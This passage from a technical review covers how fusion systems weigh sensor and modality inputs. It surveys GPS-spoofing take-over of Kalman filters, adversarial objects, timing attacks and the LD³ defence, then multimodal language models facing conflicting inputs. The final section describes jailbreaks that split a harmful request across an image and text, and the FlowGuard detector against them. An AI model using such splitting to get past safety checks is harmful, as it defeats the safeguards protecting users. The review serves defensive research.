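| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 63.6 | 67.9 | 63.5 | 65.2 |
| CMT, tested by Zhao and colleagues | 70.3 | – | – | – | 61.4 | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| SARFusion | 71.1 | – | – | – | 69.2 | 64.8 | 68.3 |

MoME performs better than Grace-BEV when LiDAR fails, including in the Grace-BEV study's own comparison, where MoME scores 40.6. Much of the difference probably comes from MoME's underlying detector, CMT, which already scores 38.3 without a router. Grace-BEV does slightly better when the cameras fail.

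SARFusion leads MoME by only 1.3 points in fog, while the two studies' scores for CMT in fog differ by 4.9 points, so the weather results can't show which system is better. Zhao and colleagues did not include MoME in their comparison.

Other systems rely on the scene alone. Wei and colleagues cite one that adjusts the weights of colour and infrared images according to the lighting. *AW-MoE* (2026) classifies the weather from a camera image and then sends LiDAR and radar data to experts trained for that weather. The camera is a possible weak point, because a corrupted image could cause LiDAR and radar data to go to the wrong experts even when both sensors are working properly.

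### How attention can stop adapting

Attention is supposed to change its weights to suit each input. Ni, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RollingQ* on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of clips of everyday actions. A model that combined picture and sound using attention was 67.0% accurate, compared with 68.0% for one that concatenated the features. When they replaced the sound with random noise, the attention model still gave the noise most of its attention.

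They trace this to a self-reinforcing cycle during training. In their model, a single query collects the information for the final answer. A modality's share of the attention depends mainly on the cosine similarity between its keys and the query.

1. At the start, the query points in a random direction, so both modalities get similar attention.
2. The sound features become useful sooner, and training turns the query towards the sound keys.
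3. The sound now has more influence on the answer, so each training step makes larger corrections to the network that processes it.
4. The sound features improve faster than the picture features and attract still more attention.

By the end, the keys for sound and picture are far apart. Noise fed into the sound network produces keys at the edge of the sound group, but these are still closer to the query than the picture keys. The attention weights therefore depend mostly on which modality a feature comes from, and much less on whether it is informative. The favoured modality may not be the better one. Here attention favours sound, although a sound-only model scored 53.9% on the same data and a picture-only model scored 57.0%.

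The remedy, also called RollingQ, turns the query away from the favoured modality during training. It first measures the imbalance as the average of

cos θ(sound) − cos θ(picture)

where each θ is the angle between the query and that modality's average key. If the imbalance exceeds a threshold in either direction, RollingQ rotates the query towards a mixture of the two average key directions. The sound direction gets a weight of

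α = ½[1 + tanh(−ρ × imbalance)]

and the picture direction gets 1 − α. The constant ρ sets the strength of the correction. With an imbalance of 0.5 and ρ = 2, α is about 0.12, so the new query points mostly towards the picture keys. The picture network then receives larger corrections and can catch up. Training can turn the query back towards the sound, and RollingQ rotates it again if the imbalance grows too large.

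RollingQ raised accuracy on clean clips to 69.3%. The correlation between the attention weights and whether the sound was noise rose from 0.44 to 0.78, so the weights responded much more to the input. On the CREMA-D emotion clips, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 51.9%, compared with 49.3% for concatenation.

RollingQ is only a partial repair. With the sound at the highest noise level, accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds was 40.6% with RollingQ and 34.7% without it, both far below the picture-only model's 57.0%. The theory behind RollingQ covers only one attention layer, and the gain on clean clips was smaller with two layers (from 69.1% to 70.1%).

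### Few tests with attackers

Most of these experiments involve missing sensors, simulated weather or random noise. An attacker can supply a LiDAR scan with a normal number of points and normal-looking features, and Grace-BEV's router would probably not lower α much in response. Modality dropout doesn't prepare a model for this either, because it trains the model on missing data rather than false data. The gated model that Yang and colleagues attacked did much worse once the attacker knew about the gate.

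*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* describes itself as the first systematic test of camera-radar fusion under attack. One of its five models has a gated fusion module and estimates the distance to everything in the scene. Strong blurring of the camera images increased that model's average error about fivefold, from 2.0 to 10.5, while the errors of the other two distance-estimating models roughly doubled. But an ungated model's error rose more than fourfold under vertical motion blur, so it is unclear whether the gate caused the larger increase.

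The paper attributes the models' lower sensitivity to false radar data partly to learned weights and to filters that discard doubtful radar points. The models generally treat the camera as trustworthy and have no equivalent protection against bad images. The paper proposes estimating the reliability of both sensors and switching to a camera-only or mainly radar-based branch when one sensor fails badly, but it does not test this design. Its attacks were fairly weak because they applied standard distortions such as blur without using knowledge of the model.

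## Attacks that turn the weighting against its user

If a system continually adjusts how much weight it gives each input, an attacker can falsify an input and also try to influence the signal that sets the weights, so that the false input counts for more or a clean one counts for less. The best-documented case concerns how self-driving cars work out their position.

A self-driving car needs to know its position to within centimetres. It usually combines GPS, which computes a position from satellite signals, with motion sensors, which measure acceleration and turning, and LiDAR software, which matches laser scans to a stored map. In GPS spoofing, someone transmits false satellite signals so that the receiver computes the wrong position. Many researchers expected combining the sources, known as fusion, to defeat spoofing, because GPS alone does not determine the result. *Drift with Devil* (Shen,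 Won and colleagues, 2020) tested this expectation on the localisation software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system already used for taxis in China. The software's reported accuracy was about 5 cm.

### How the filter weights and rejects readings

The Apollo software uses a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate x of the car's position and a variance P for that estimate. The motion sensors move the estimate forward between readings, and P grows. When a GPS or LiDAR reading z arrives with its own variance R, the filter moves the estimate towards it. In one dimension,

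x_new = x + K(z − x), where K = P/(P + R)

K is again the inverse-variance weight, with the filter's own estimate as one of the two sources. The update reduces the variance to (1 − K)P.

Unlike the plain weighting rule, the filter first applies an outlier test. It treats a reading as an outlier if

(z − x)²/(P + R) > 3.84

and then discards it or uses only part of it. If the stated variances are right, about 5% of sound readings fail this test.

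An uncertain filter gives GPS more weight and also accepts larger gaps, because P appears in both formulas. This weakens the test, which is meant to stop false GPS readings from moving the estimate far. The table shows the combined effect for a GPS receiver with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, using made-up but plausible numbers.

| | Confident filter | Uncertain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's standard deviation | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
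| Weight on the GPS reading | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Largest gap that passes the test | 0.44 m | 0.88 m |
| Largest shift from one reading | 0.09 m | 0.70 m |

Suppose the uncertain filter has just accepted the largest shift. Its estimate is now 0.70 m from the truth, but its standard deviation has fallen from 0.4 m to 0.18 m, because accepting a reading always lowers the standard deviation. A correct LiDAR reading then arrives with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The test statistic is 0.70²/(0.18² + 0.3²), or about 4.0, so the filter treats the correct reading as an outlier.

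### The take-over effect

Shen and colleagues searched for the most damaging false GPS readings in each 10-second window of a four-minute drive in California. In 76.0% of the windows, fusion kept even the best attack from moving the position estimate by 0.895 m, the smallest deviation they considered harmful on a local road. The first false reading shifted the estimate by at most 0.06 m, and the LiDAR software, which supplied five readings for every one from GPS, corrected most of that shift before the next GPS reading. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, no attack moved the estimate by more than 0.076 m.

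In 14% of the real windows, however, the deviation exceeded 2 m and grew exponentially. GPS came to dominate the estimate, and the outlier test then rejected the LiDAR readings that would have corrected it. After that, the system behaved much as if GPS were its only source of position. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

Of the four possible causes tested, the two most clearly linked to take-over were the filter's initial uncertainty and the uncertainty that the LiDAR software attached to its own readings, with moderate correlations of 0.42 and 0.44. Motion readings and the gap between the LiDAR position and the estimate showed weaker links. Rain, fog or an outdated map can make LiDAR matching less reliable, so an attacker can exploit the uncertainty without having to cause it.

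The 14% figure understates the risk over a whole trip, because a car passes through many 10-second windows. On six recorded drives, an attack that exploited the vulnerable periods and could last up to two minutes reached the off-road deviation from at least 97% of starting points, and the deviation needed to put the car on the wrong side of the road from at least 91%. Those figures use the best attack settings for each drive; settings chosen on other drives succeeded about 84% and 81% of the time, respectively. Random false positions reached the off-road deviation only 3.7% of the time on the California drive.

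Five of the six drives came without the map that the LiDAR software needs, so Shen and colleagues supplied the car's true position as the LiDAR reading, with a fixed, typical uncertainty. The attack still worked, so take-over does not require LiDAR errors or changes in LiDAR confidence. This suggests that noise in the other sensors can also create vulnerable periods. All the tests used recordings or simulators because cost and legal restrictions on GPS spoofing ruled out a trial on a real car.

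The outlier test is a simple form of selective rejection, and more elaborate forms can fail in the same way. It excludes whatever disagrees with the current estimate, which works only while that estimate is roughly right. Once the false source has moved the estimate, the test excludes the evidence needed to correct it. Removing the test would let a single false reading move the estimate without limit, as it can under the plain rule. A rejection rule needs a reference that the suspect source has not already influenced. The odd-one-out network avoids part of this problem because it compares the modalities' current features instead of carrying an estimate forward from earlier readings.

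### Wrong answers that stay confident

GPS spoofing worked best when the fused estimate was uncertain. An attacker might also craft a false input that keeps the model's confidence high, which could reverse the covariance that dynamic fusion depends on.

In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions using sound, video and text. They changed only the sound, adding to every clip a single pattern that they had learned with full access to the model. Their main target was VideoLLaMA2, which weights its inputs by attention. On multiple-choice questions about everyday videos, their strongest attack flipped 96.0% of the answers that had been right, reducing accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%.

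The table shows the results of aiming the attack at different parts of the model. "Flipped" is the percentage of correct answers that became wrong, and the attention columns give average scores. Confidence is the typical probability the model gave to each piece of its answer, averaged over successful attacks.

| Target of the attack | Flipped | Attention to sound | Attention to video | Confidence |
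|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 9.0 | 15.5 | about 0.93 |
| Sound features | 89.1 | 13.6 | 14.0 | 0.80 |
| More attention to sound | 56.2 | 21.5 | 13.9 | 0.71 |
| Less attention to video | 18.7 | 14.0 | 13.5 | 0.84 |
| Six aims combined | 96.0 | 29.2 | 13.3 | 0.85 |

The combined attack roughly tripled the attention to the false sound, so the weighting made the damage worse instead of limiting it. But attention was probably not the main weakness, because distorting the sound features flipped far more answers than raising attention did, even though it increased attention much less.

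Mean confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85 under the combined attack, so a simple confidence alarm would probably be unreliable. Hussain and colleagues did not measure how many attacks such an alarm would catch, and the number can't be worked out from two averages. Their figures also describe confidence in the final answer, and a separate uncertainty estimate for the sound, like those in confidence-aware fusion, might have risen more.

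The 96% figure applies to a narrow setting. The same sound pattern flipped 13.8% of answers to questions about musical performances. A pattern learned from music clips flipped 89.1% of the music answers but 2.3% of answers about everyday videos. Patterns also transferred poorly between models. However, the main transfer test used a weak version of the attack, which flipped only 10.3% of answers on its original target.

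By the study's measure, the strongest pattern carried about four times as much energy as the original sound, and the version that targeted sound features carried about one and a half times as much. A check on the sound alone might detect additions that large, but Hussain and colleagues tested no defences. They also added the patterns digitally and did not test whether the patterns would still work when played through a loudspeaker in a noisy room.

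### One object that deceives two sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, showed that one physical object could deceive a car's camera and LiDAR together. They designed objects, such as a slightly damaged-looking traffic cone, whose shapes caused both detectors to miss them. This was possible because an object's shape affects both its appearance in an image and the laser points it returns.

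The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in scenes from real driving data, across three kinds of object and several fusion methods. Most of the attacks assumed full knowledge of the car's detection software. However, an object designed against one fusion method worked against another about 75% of the time, so an attacker with only a similar system might still succeed fairly often.

The researchers also 3D-printed the objects. A real LiDAR system failed to detect one of the printed objects in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene, both sensors missed the object at 85% to 90% of the positions tested. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

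Using two sensors that work on different physical principles gives little protection against an attack on the object itself, because both observe the same object. An odd-one-out network would not find one sensor inconsistent with the other, and shifting weight between them would not reveal the cone.

### Genuine data from the wrong moment

Timing attacks can leave every image and laser scan unaltered. Cameras typically record 30 to 60 frames a second and LiDARs 10 to 20, so a car has to pair each image with a scan taken at nearly the same moment. Common software pairs them by timestamp without checking that their contents match. If an attacker falsifies the timestamps, the software can pair a current image with an old scan.

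*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) found that delaying LiDAR by a single frame reduced average precision for detecting cars by up to 88.5%. At 10 frames a second, one frame lasts a tenth of a second, during which a car approaching at 20 m/s moves 2 m. The camera mattered more for tracking cars over several frames, and delaying it by three frames reduced tracking accuracy by 73%. Which sensor's delay is more dangerous therefore depends on the task, so a single fixed ranking of the sensors would be wrong for one of the two.

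Neither confidence nor ordinary consistency checks are well suited to detecting a delayed scan. An old LiDAR scan is still clean, so the LiDAR network's confidence need not fall. Shahriar and colleagues argue that existing checks have a similar gap. A car in a scan that is a tenth of a second old still moves like a car and appears in a plausible setting, and such a small delay may not create an obvious conflict between the sensors.

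The attacker needs access to the car's internal network or one of its computers, which is much harder to get than a position beside the road. The researchers showed that the attack was feasible on a laboratory version of such a network, and in a full driving simulation it caused collisions and braking for obstacles that were not there. The standard method for synchronising clocks in these networks has no built-in cryptographic authentication. Adding it would block some of these attacks, but a compromised sensor computer could still put false timestamps on its own data.

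### Limiting the damage from outside the filter

One defence is to limit how far any source can move the estimate, whatever its confidence. The limit has to cover accumulated error as well as each reading, because a shift of 0.1 m every second adds up to 1 m in ten seconds. In most of the GPS tests, small shifts stayed harmless only because LiDAR kept correcting them. However, the filter can't measure the accumulated error once its own estimate is wrong.

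LD³, the defence proposed in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023), uses lane markings as an outside reference. A camera measures how far the car is from the centre of its lane, and the fused position and a map give a second measurement of the same distance. If false GPS moves the fused position to the right, the car steers left to compensate, and the two measurements diverge. The camera measurement suits this role because the localisation system does not normally use it. In tests, two LiDAR map-matching programs also barely depended on lane markings.

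LD³ adds up disagreement over time. At each check, with d as the gap between the two measurements in metres, it updates a running total:

S_new = max(0, S + d − 0.6)

The detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.1. In normal driving the gap always stayed below 0.6 m, so the total stayed at zero. A steady gap of 0.65 m would add 0.05 at each check and set off the alarm on the third check, a fraction of a second later.

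The defence detected all 562 simulated attacks on recorded drives and raised no false alarms. Those rates are somewhat biased in its favour, because the researchers chose the alarm settings using the same recordings. The results were equally good on a separate 25 km night drive, with 98 attacked and 98 normal stretches of road.

A simpler version of the defence braked after the alarm but kept steering by the fused position. On one motorway recording, it detected every attack, but more than 75% still reached the harmful deviation. At motorway speed the car took about seven seconds to stop, long enough for the false position to steer it out of its lane.

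LD³ therefore changes the weights as well. It does not rely only on the uncertainty that each source reports, since an attacker may control that. Instead, it remembers how far each source has recently placed the car from the lane centre, and treats the source with the larger total as less certain:

uncertainty of source i = sᵢ / √(s₁s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two totals. If they are 4 and 1, the uncertainties are 2 and 0.5, and the inverse-variance rule would give the sources weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The full method blends these values with the reported uncertainties. With this weighting, no attack reached the harmful deviation. Four cars on the motorway recordings briefly crossed a lane line but returned to the lane before stopping.

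This memory is specific to stopping in a lane, where a large deviation is suspicious whichever source reports it. It might penalise the correct source if the car really had drifted far from the centre. But it protects against false lane markings as well as false GPS. When the researchers simulated an attack on the lane camera instead, the car's maximum deviation averaged only 0.08 m.

An attacker with full knowledge of LD³ could cause a calculated deviation of at most 0.7 m without setting off the alarm if the camera measurement is exact. The limit rises to between 1.06 and 1.29 m, depending on the drive, if the attacker could wait for a rare, large camera error and control the fused position precisely. That is below the 1.3 m that the 2023 study counts as harmful on local roads, but above the 0.895 m that the 2020 study used for narrower lanes. The bound is useful, but whether it is tight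 enough depends on the road.

The defence was also tested at low speed on a full-size vehicle. At 4 m/s, the vehicle stopped an average of 5 cm from the lane centre with the defence and drifted 2.59 m without it. However, the lane positions came from the map and the car's unaltered location, so the test covered the response to an attack but not the camera's ability to find the lane.

LD³ has to switch off where there are no lane markings, such as at junctions. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal in such places, and the attacker could not choose where a vulnerable period would occur. The defence also assumes that nobody attacks the localisation and the lane camera together. The researchers consider such a joint attack very hard to coordinate, though a single object, like the 3D-printed cone, can sometimes affect two sensors without any coordination.

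Other outside references have proved weaker. One existing check predicts a vehicle's motion from its control commands and compares the prediction with GPS. It works on drones and small robots, but it did little better than guessing on the car recordings, because cars are harder to model and much smaller errors are dangerous. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) adds that spoofing can corrupt a motion model before anyone detects the attack. Like the outlier test, the check then relies on a reference that already contains the error.

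Stopping the car limits the damage but lets the attacker halt it in a traffic lane. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) try instead to keep the car's position estimate usable. They detect spoofing by comparing lane detection with a detailed map, then calculate a new position with another Kalman filter. They report timely detection and recovery in a simulator and on public driving data. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen and colleagues had warned that correcting the position this way is itself a fusion problem, open to the same take-over effect.

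## How large multimodal models handle conflicting inputs

A large multimodal model, such as Google's Gemini, is a language model that also takes images and often sound and video. An encoder turns each image or stretch of sound into tokens in the same numerical format as words, and the model processes all the tokens together. It has no gate, router or fusion weight for each modality, so a defender has no single number to inspect or correct. Instead, the model spreads attention over thousands of tokens in dozens of layers, and training determines only indirectly how much an answer depends on the picture or the sound.

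Training tends to favour text. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models learn from far more text than images or sound, and that the encoders are small additions to a large language model. Redundancy in the training data makes this worse, because the overlap that makes a cross-check possible also lets a model answer without using one of its inputs. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (Ma and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a model asked which instrument is playing. It can usually work out the answer from the picture, and training rewards that answer just as much as one based on the sound.

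Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) found in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* that the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave 81% of its attention to text tokens. But the attention an input receives is an imperfect guide to how much it influences the answer, as the SoundBreak attacks on sound also suggested. A more direct test is to give the model contradictory inputs and see which one its answer agrees with.

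### Replacing one, two or three inputs

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) presents such a test, OMD-Bench, built around 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog or a guitar being played. Each example has a video, a sound recording and a written description of the same thing. People could identify the object or event from any one of these about 93% to 95% of the time. The 255 questions also need some general knowledge, such as how many strings a guitar has. Each question has five options: the right answer, three answers that would be right for other objects, and a refusal to answer.

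The researchers replaced every possible combination of the three inputs with material about other objects. They used real and AI-generated versions of the clips, which gave 4,080 test cases. Human annotators decided when the evidence was too poor to answer. The table gives the refusal rates of four of the ten models on the AI-generated clips.

| | None replaced | One replaced | Two replaced | All replaced |
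|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 3.9 | 10.5 | 28.5 | 63.9 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

Compared with people, models refuse too often when one good input remains and too rarely when none does. The first failure is debatable, because when two inputs are replaced, the three usually show three different things and nothing in them identifies the original. People could probably still answer because a randomly chosen replacement often matches none of the multiple-choice options. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options for two Qwen3-Omni models, accuracy fell by more than 60 percentage points with two inputs replaced, compared with 25 points with all three intact. Outside a multiple-choice test, refusing may well be the right response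 to three contradictory inputs.

Answering when all three inputs are wrong is harder to excuse, and VideoLLaMA2 did so about 85% of the time. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% with no inputs replaced to 70.5% with two replaced, while its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Asking the models to reason step by step brought eight of the ten closer to the human standard for refusals, but it also pushed confidence close to 100% at every level of corruption in six of the eight models whose confidence the researchers could measure.

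The inputs also differed greatly in influence. Replacing only the text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, replacing only the video lowered it by 6.1, and replacing only the sound barely changed it. With two inputs replaced, models were right 79.6% of the time when the text was left unchanged, 68.7% when the video was, and 36.4% when the sound was. People recognised the objects about equally well from each input, so a lack of information in the sound doesn't explain these differences. However, the researchers acknowledge that the written descriptions may contain extra clues.

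### When the question names the input

MMA-Bench, the test by Chen and colleagues, makes the task easier by specifying which input the model should use. It has 658 clips in which a visible object makes the only sound, and a copy of each with the soundtrack swapped for a different sound. For every clip, one question asks what the video shows and another asks what the sound is. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

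| Model | Picture question, matching sound | Picture question, swapped sound | Sound question, matching sound | Sound question, swapped sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9 | 94.1 | 59.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 18.5 |

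When the sound and picture conflicted, Qwen2.5-Omni and VideoLLaMA2 became less accurate on questions about either one, so each used both inputs but could not suppress the misleading one. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite relied almost entirely on the picture. It answered questions about the picture as accurately as it did on matching clips, but it almost never identified a swapped sound. Testing only on matching clips would not have revealed this, because there it got 59.2% of the sound questions right.

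Qwen2.5-Omni scored higher on sound questions with the soundtrack silenced (54.4%) than with it playing (46.6%), so it must have been inferring the sound from the picture. Text could mislead it even more easily. A short false caption, such as "Vehicle" on a clip with no vehicle, cut its accuracy to 37.8% on picture questions and 12.0% on sound questions, even though the picture and sound still agreed.

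### Newer models and the gap to people

C3PO, published in August 2026, tests newer models on about 3,400 items built from 25 templates. Some items spread the answer over several inputs, and others include a deliberate contradiction. The items are not multiple choice. People scored 88.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.2%, Gemini 3 Flash 72.5% and Qwen3-Omni 44.0%. The Gemini scores may be slightly too high, since a Gemini model wrote the items.

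Across ten models, Mukherjee and colleagues attribute 86–95% of failures to the model following one input and ignoring the rest, and the remaining failures to it combining the inputs incompletely. In the hardest template, a video shows an event with a visible cause while a voice confidently blames something else. The model has to reject the voice using only the video.

Accuracy was 56 points higher in the easiest template, where a still image can settle a disagreement between the video and the sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better on conflicts with a still image (85.6%) than on those with only video and sound (65.0%). These results fit the rule that a third source helps identify a false one, but they aren't a clean test of it, because items in the easiest template also contain an explicit spoken disclaimer, for example that a ruler in the picture is only illustrative. A model can therefore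 resolve the conflict from the words alone.

### Training on conflicts in both directions

Ma and Lin measure how much a picture influences answers about sound by recombining real clips. They take two clips that share a question, such as "Is there a cello sound?", but have different answers. Call the "yes" clip o and the "no" clip x. Pairing each picture with each soundtrack gives four combinations. For each, m is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", with the first subscript for the picture and the second for the sound:

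sound effect E_A = ½[(m_oo − m_ox) + (m_xo − m_xx)]

picture effect E_V = ½[(m_oo − m_xo) + (m_ox − m_xx)]

shortcut index = |E_V| / (|E_A| + |E_V|)

Suppose the matching pairs give margins of +2 and −2, and both mismatched pairs give 0. The sound and picture effects are then both 2 and the index is 0.5, so the picture matters as much as the sound. If the mismatched pairs instead gave −1.5 when only the picture showed a cello and +1.5 when only the soundtrack contained one, the sound effect would be 3.5, the picture effect 0.5 and the index 0.125. A model that ignored the picture would score 0, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.48.

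Their remedy, DMC-Repair, trains the model on the same four combinations. The correct label follows the soundtrack when the question is about sound, and the picture when the question is about the picture. In a set of four for a sound question, each picture appears once with "yes" and once with "no", so the picture alone doesn't predict the label. Whether the picture and sound match doesn't predict it either. The model has to use the question to select the right input.

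Ma and Lin used 510 held-out conflicting combinations to compare this training with simpler kinds. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed each input. The last column excludes invalid outputs, which had no readable "yes" or "no".

| Training examples | Followed sound | Followed picture | Invalid | Followed sound, valid answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.8 | 56.6 | 0.6 | 43.0 |
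| Conflicts in both directions | 61.3 | 30.5 | 8.2 | 67.0 |
| Conflicts in one direction | 45.1 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 55.1 |
| Modality dropout | 43.8 | 41.6 | 14.6 | 51.1 |
| Conflicts labelled "mismatch" | 33.6 | 29.9 | 36.5 | 52.8 |

Modality dropout helped much less, as expected of training on missing inputs. Its result looks slightly better when invalid outputs are excluded, but it still trails training in both directions by 16 points. The model trained to report mismatches came last, partly because the test counted those reports as failures. The reports might be useful to a designer who wanted an alarm, but the model produced them in only about a third of the conflicts.

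The figures in the table come from training a small set of added parameters. Updating the whole language model gave a smaller gain, 13.7 points. That version also improved on everyday sounds from a dataset it had not trained on, where the share of answers following the sound rose from 44.4% to 62.5%.

By contrast, rewarding a model for describing its inputs well increased the picture's influence on its answers to questions about sound. This happened in three versions of the approach, in which a second model graded the descriptions. One grader gave credit for visual descriptions about three times as often as for descriptions of sound.

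Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Omni on conflicts, using 1,207 matching clips and ten swapped versions of each. Its accuracy on sound questions with a swapped soundtrack rose from 25.2% to 79.8%, far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the training did not include false captions, and adding one still cut its accuracy on sound questions from 88.1% to 28.6%. On a separate test of whether a clip's sound and picture belong together, it scored 49.6% both before and after training, no better than guessing. The model had learned to use the input named in the question but not to detect a mismatch.

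### Training against irrelevant inputs

Inputs that are irrelevant to a question can still interfere with a model's answer. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) call this modality interference in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They added misleading sentences to image-recognition questions and attached unrelated or blank images to text questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, recognised 97.0% of objects in one photo collection, but only 57.4% with the most harmful added text.

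Their training method has three parts:

1. Mix ordinary examples with copies in which the irrelevant input has changed but the right answer has not.
2. Compute a worst-case change to the model's internal features for the irrelevant input, and train on that as well.
3. Add a penalty when the model's answer probabilities differ between the original and the changed version.

The third part uses redundancy in an unusual way, by treating the two versions of an example as repeated evidence for the same answer, even if only one modality carries that answer.

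After training, LLaVA scored 99.0% with the misleading text, but a high score was expected because the training had included the same photo collection and the same kind of text. Unrelated screenshots were a fairer test because none had appeared in training. Before training, they lowered the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a general-knowledge exam from 69.3% to 57.0%. After training, they lowered it only from 69.8% to 69.7%. The benefit was smaller on science questions from a dataset that Cai and colleagues had not used in training, where training raised accuracy with screenshots from 79.6% to 82.6% but reduced accuracy without them from 85.6% to 84.1%.

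### Obeying an instruction and finding the reliable source

In all three training methods, the relevant input is known in advance, either because the question specifies it or because the designer knows that the other input is irrelevant. Defending against tampering is harder because the system has to identify which input is false.

The distinction is clearest in a method for switching a model between its inputs without retraining. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, look for a few attention heads that decide whether an answer follows the picture or the accompanying text. (A head is one of the many small units that each compute their own attention weights.) The method works as follows:

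1. Take ten examples in which the picture and the text support different answers. Run the model on the picture alone, on the text alone and on both.
2. Copy one head's output from the picture-only run into the combined run, and measure how far the answer shifts towards the picture. Repeat this with the text-only run and for every head.
3. Keep the 30 heads, out of more than 1,000, that have the strongest effect in both directions.
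4. When the model answers a new question, raise those heads' attention scores for the chosen input and lower them for the other.

Step 4 changes the attention scores by up to 30 in each direction. Attention weights depend on the exponential of these scores, so the most influential heads almost stop using the other input, though the rest of the model still receives it.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,000 conflicting examples, as the percentage of answers that matched each input.

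| Inputs and method | Matched picture | Matched text |
|---|---|---|
| Picture alone | 85.4 | – |
| Text alone | – | 87.9 |
| Both, no steering | 47.3 | 42.2 |
| Both, told to use the picture | 61.1 | 28.5 |
| Both, steered towards the picture | 79.5 | 5.3 |
| Both, steered towards the text | 1.3 | 86.8 |

Steering works much better than a written instruction, but removing the text works even better. Keeping both inputs is worthwhile only because they often agree, and the model was right 94.5% of the time when they did. Pan and colleagues therefore added a version that steers strongly only when the picture-only and text-only predictions differ. On the examples used to set its threshold, this version detected 83% of conflicts but also flagged 26% of the pairs that agreed.

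Even this version needs someone to choose in advance which input the model should follow. If an attacker controls that input, steering makes the attack more effective. Pan and colleagues leave open how to find the reliable input automatically.

Without steering, the model responds disproportionately to changes in input quality. Heavy blurring reduced its accuracy on the picture alone from 85.4% to 65.1%. When contradictory text accompanied the picture, blurring reduced the share of answers that matched the picture from 47.3% to 3.2%. Confidence-aware fusion also gives a degraded picture less weight, but here the picture lost nearly all its influence while the model could still answer most questions from it alone.

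### FlowGuard: comparing single and combined inputs

Some attacks on large multimodal models are jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce harmful content that it should refuse. An attacker can split a harmful request between an image and text so that each looks harmless alone and, as with the hateful memes, only the combination is harmful.

FlowGuard, developed by Yeon and colleagues, examines how combining the inputs changes the model's output. It runs the model on the text alone, on the image with a neutral request such as "Describe this image", and on the two together. Each run gives a set of probabilities for the first token of the reply, written P_t, P_v and P_m. FlowGuard reduces these to four numbers:

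- U_v = D(P_m ‖ P_t), the difference between the combined output and the text-only output
- U_t = D(P_m ‖ P_v), the difference between the combined output and the image-only output
- R = 1 − JSD(P_t ‖ P_v), the agreement between the two single-input outputs
- S = ½[H(P_t) + H(P_v)] − H(P_m), the amount by which combining the inputs reduces uncertainty

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, JSD is a symmetric version of it that lies between 0 and 1, and H is entropy. The letters come from the split of information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, but these numbers only roughly approximate those quantities. If the single-input outputs have entropies of 3 and 2 bits and the combined output has 1 bit, S is 1.5. If the combined output has 3 bits, S is −0.5, meaning the second input made the model less certain.

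FlowGuard's anomaly detector learns from 10,000 harmless image-question pairs which sets of four numbers are normal, and needs no examples of attacks. When a new pair looks abnormal, FlowGuard blocks the reply, so it doesn't have to decide whether the image or the question is at fault.

FlowGuard distinguished attacks from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.942. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced the success rate of an attack that altered both image and text from 96.0% to 8.7%, and no type of attack succeeded more than 14.2% of the time. FlowGuard wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs. It was weakest against text-only attacks, where Llama Guard 4, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe content, generally did better.

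Agreement between the inputs was a poor warning sign. On one collection of attacks, R alone had an AUC of about 0.32, and a value below 0.5 suggests that the attacked inputs tended to agree more than the harmless ones. An alarm based only on disagreement would therefore have tended to flag harmless inputs over attacked ones. This may be because the reply to a harmless question often begins differently from a description of the picture. S alone had an AUC above 0.88.

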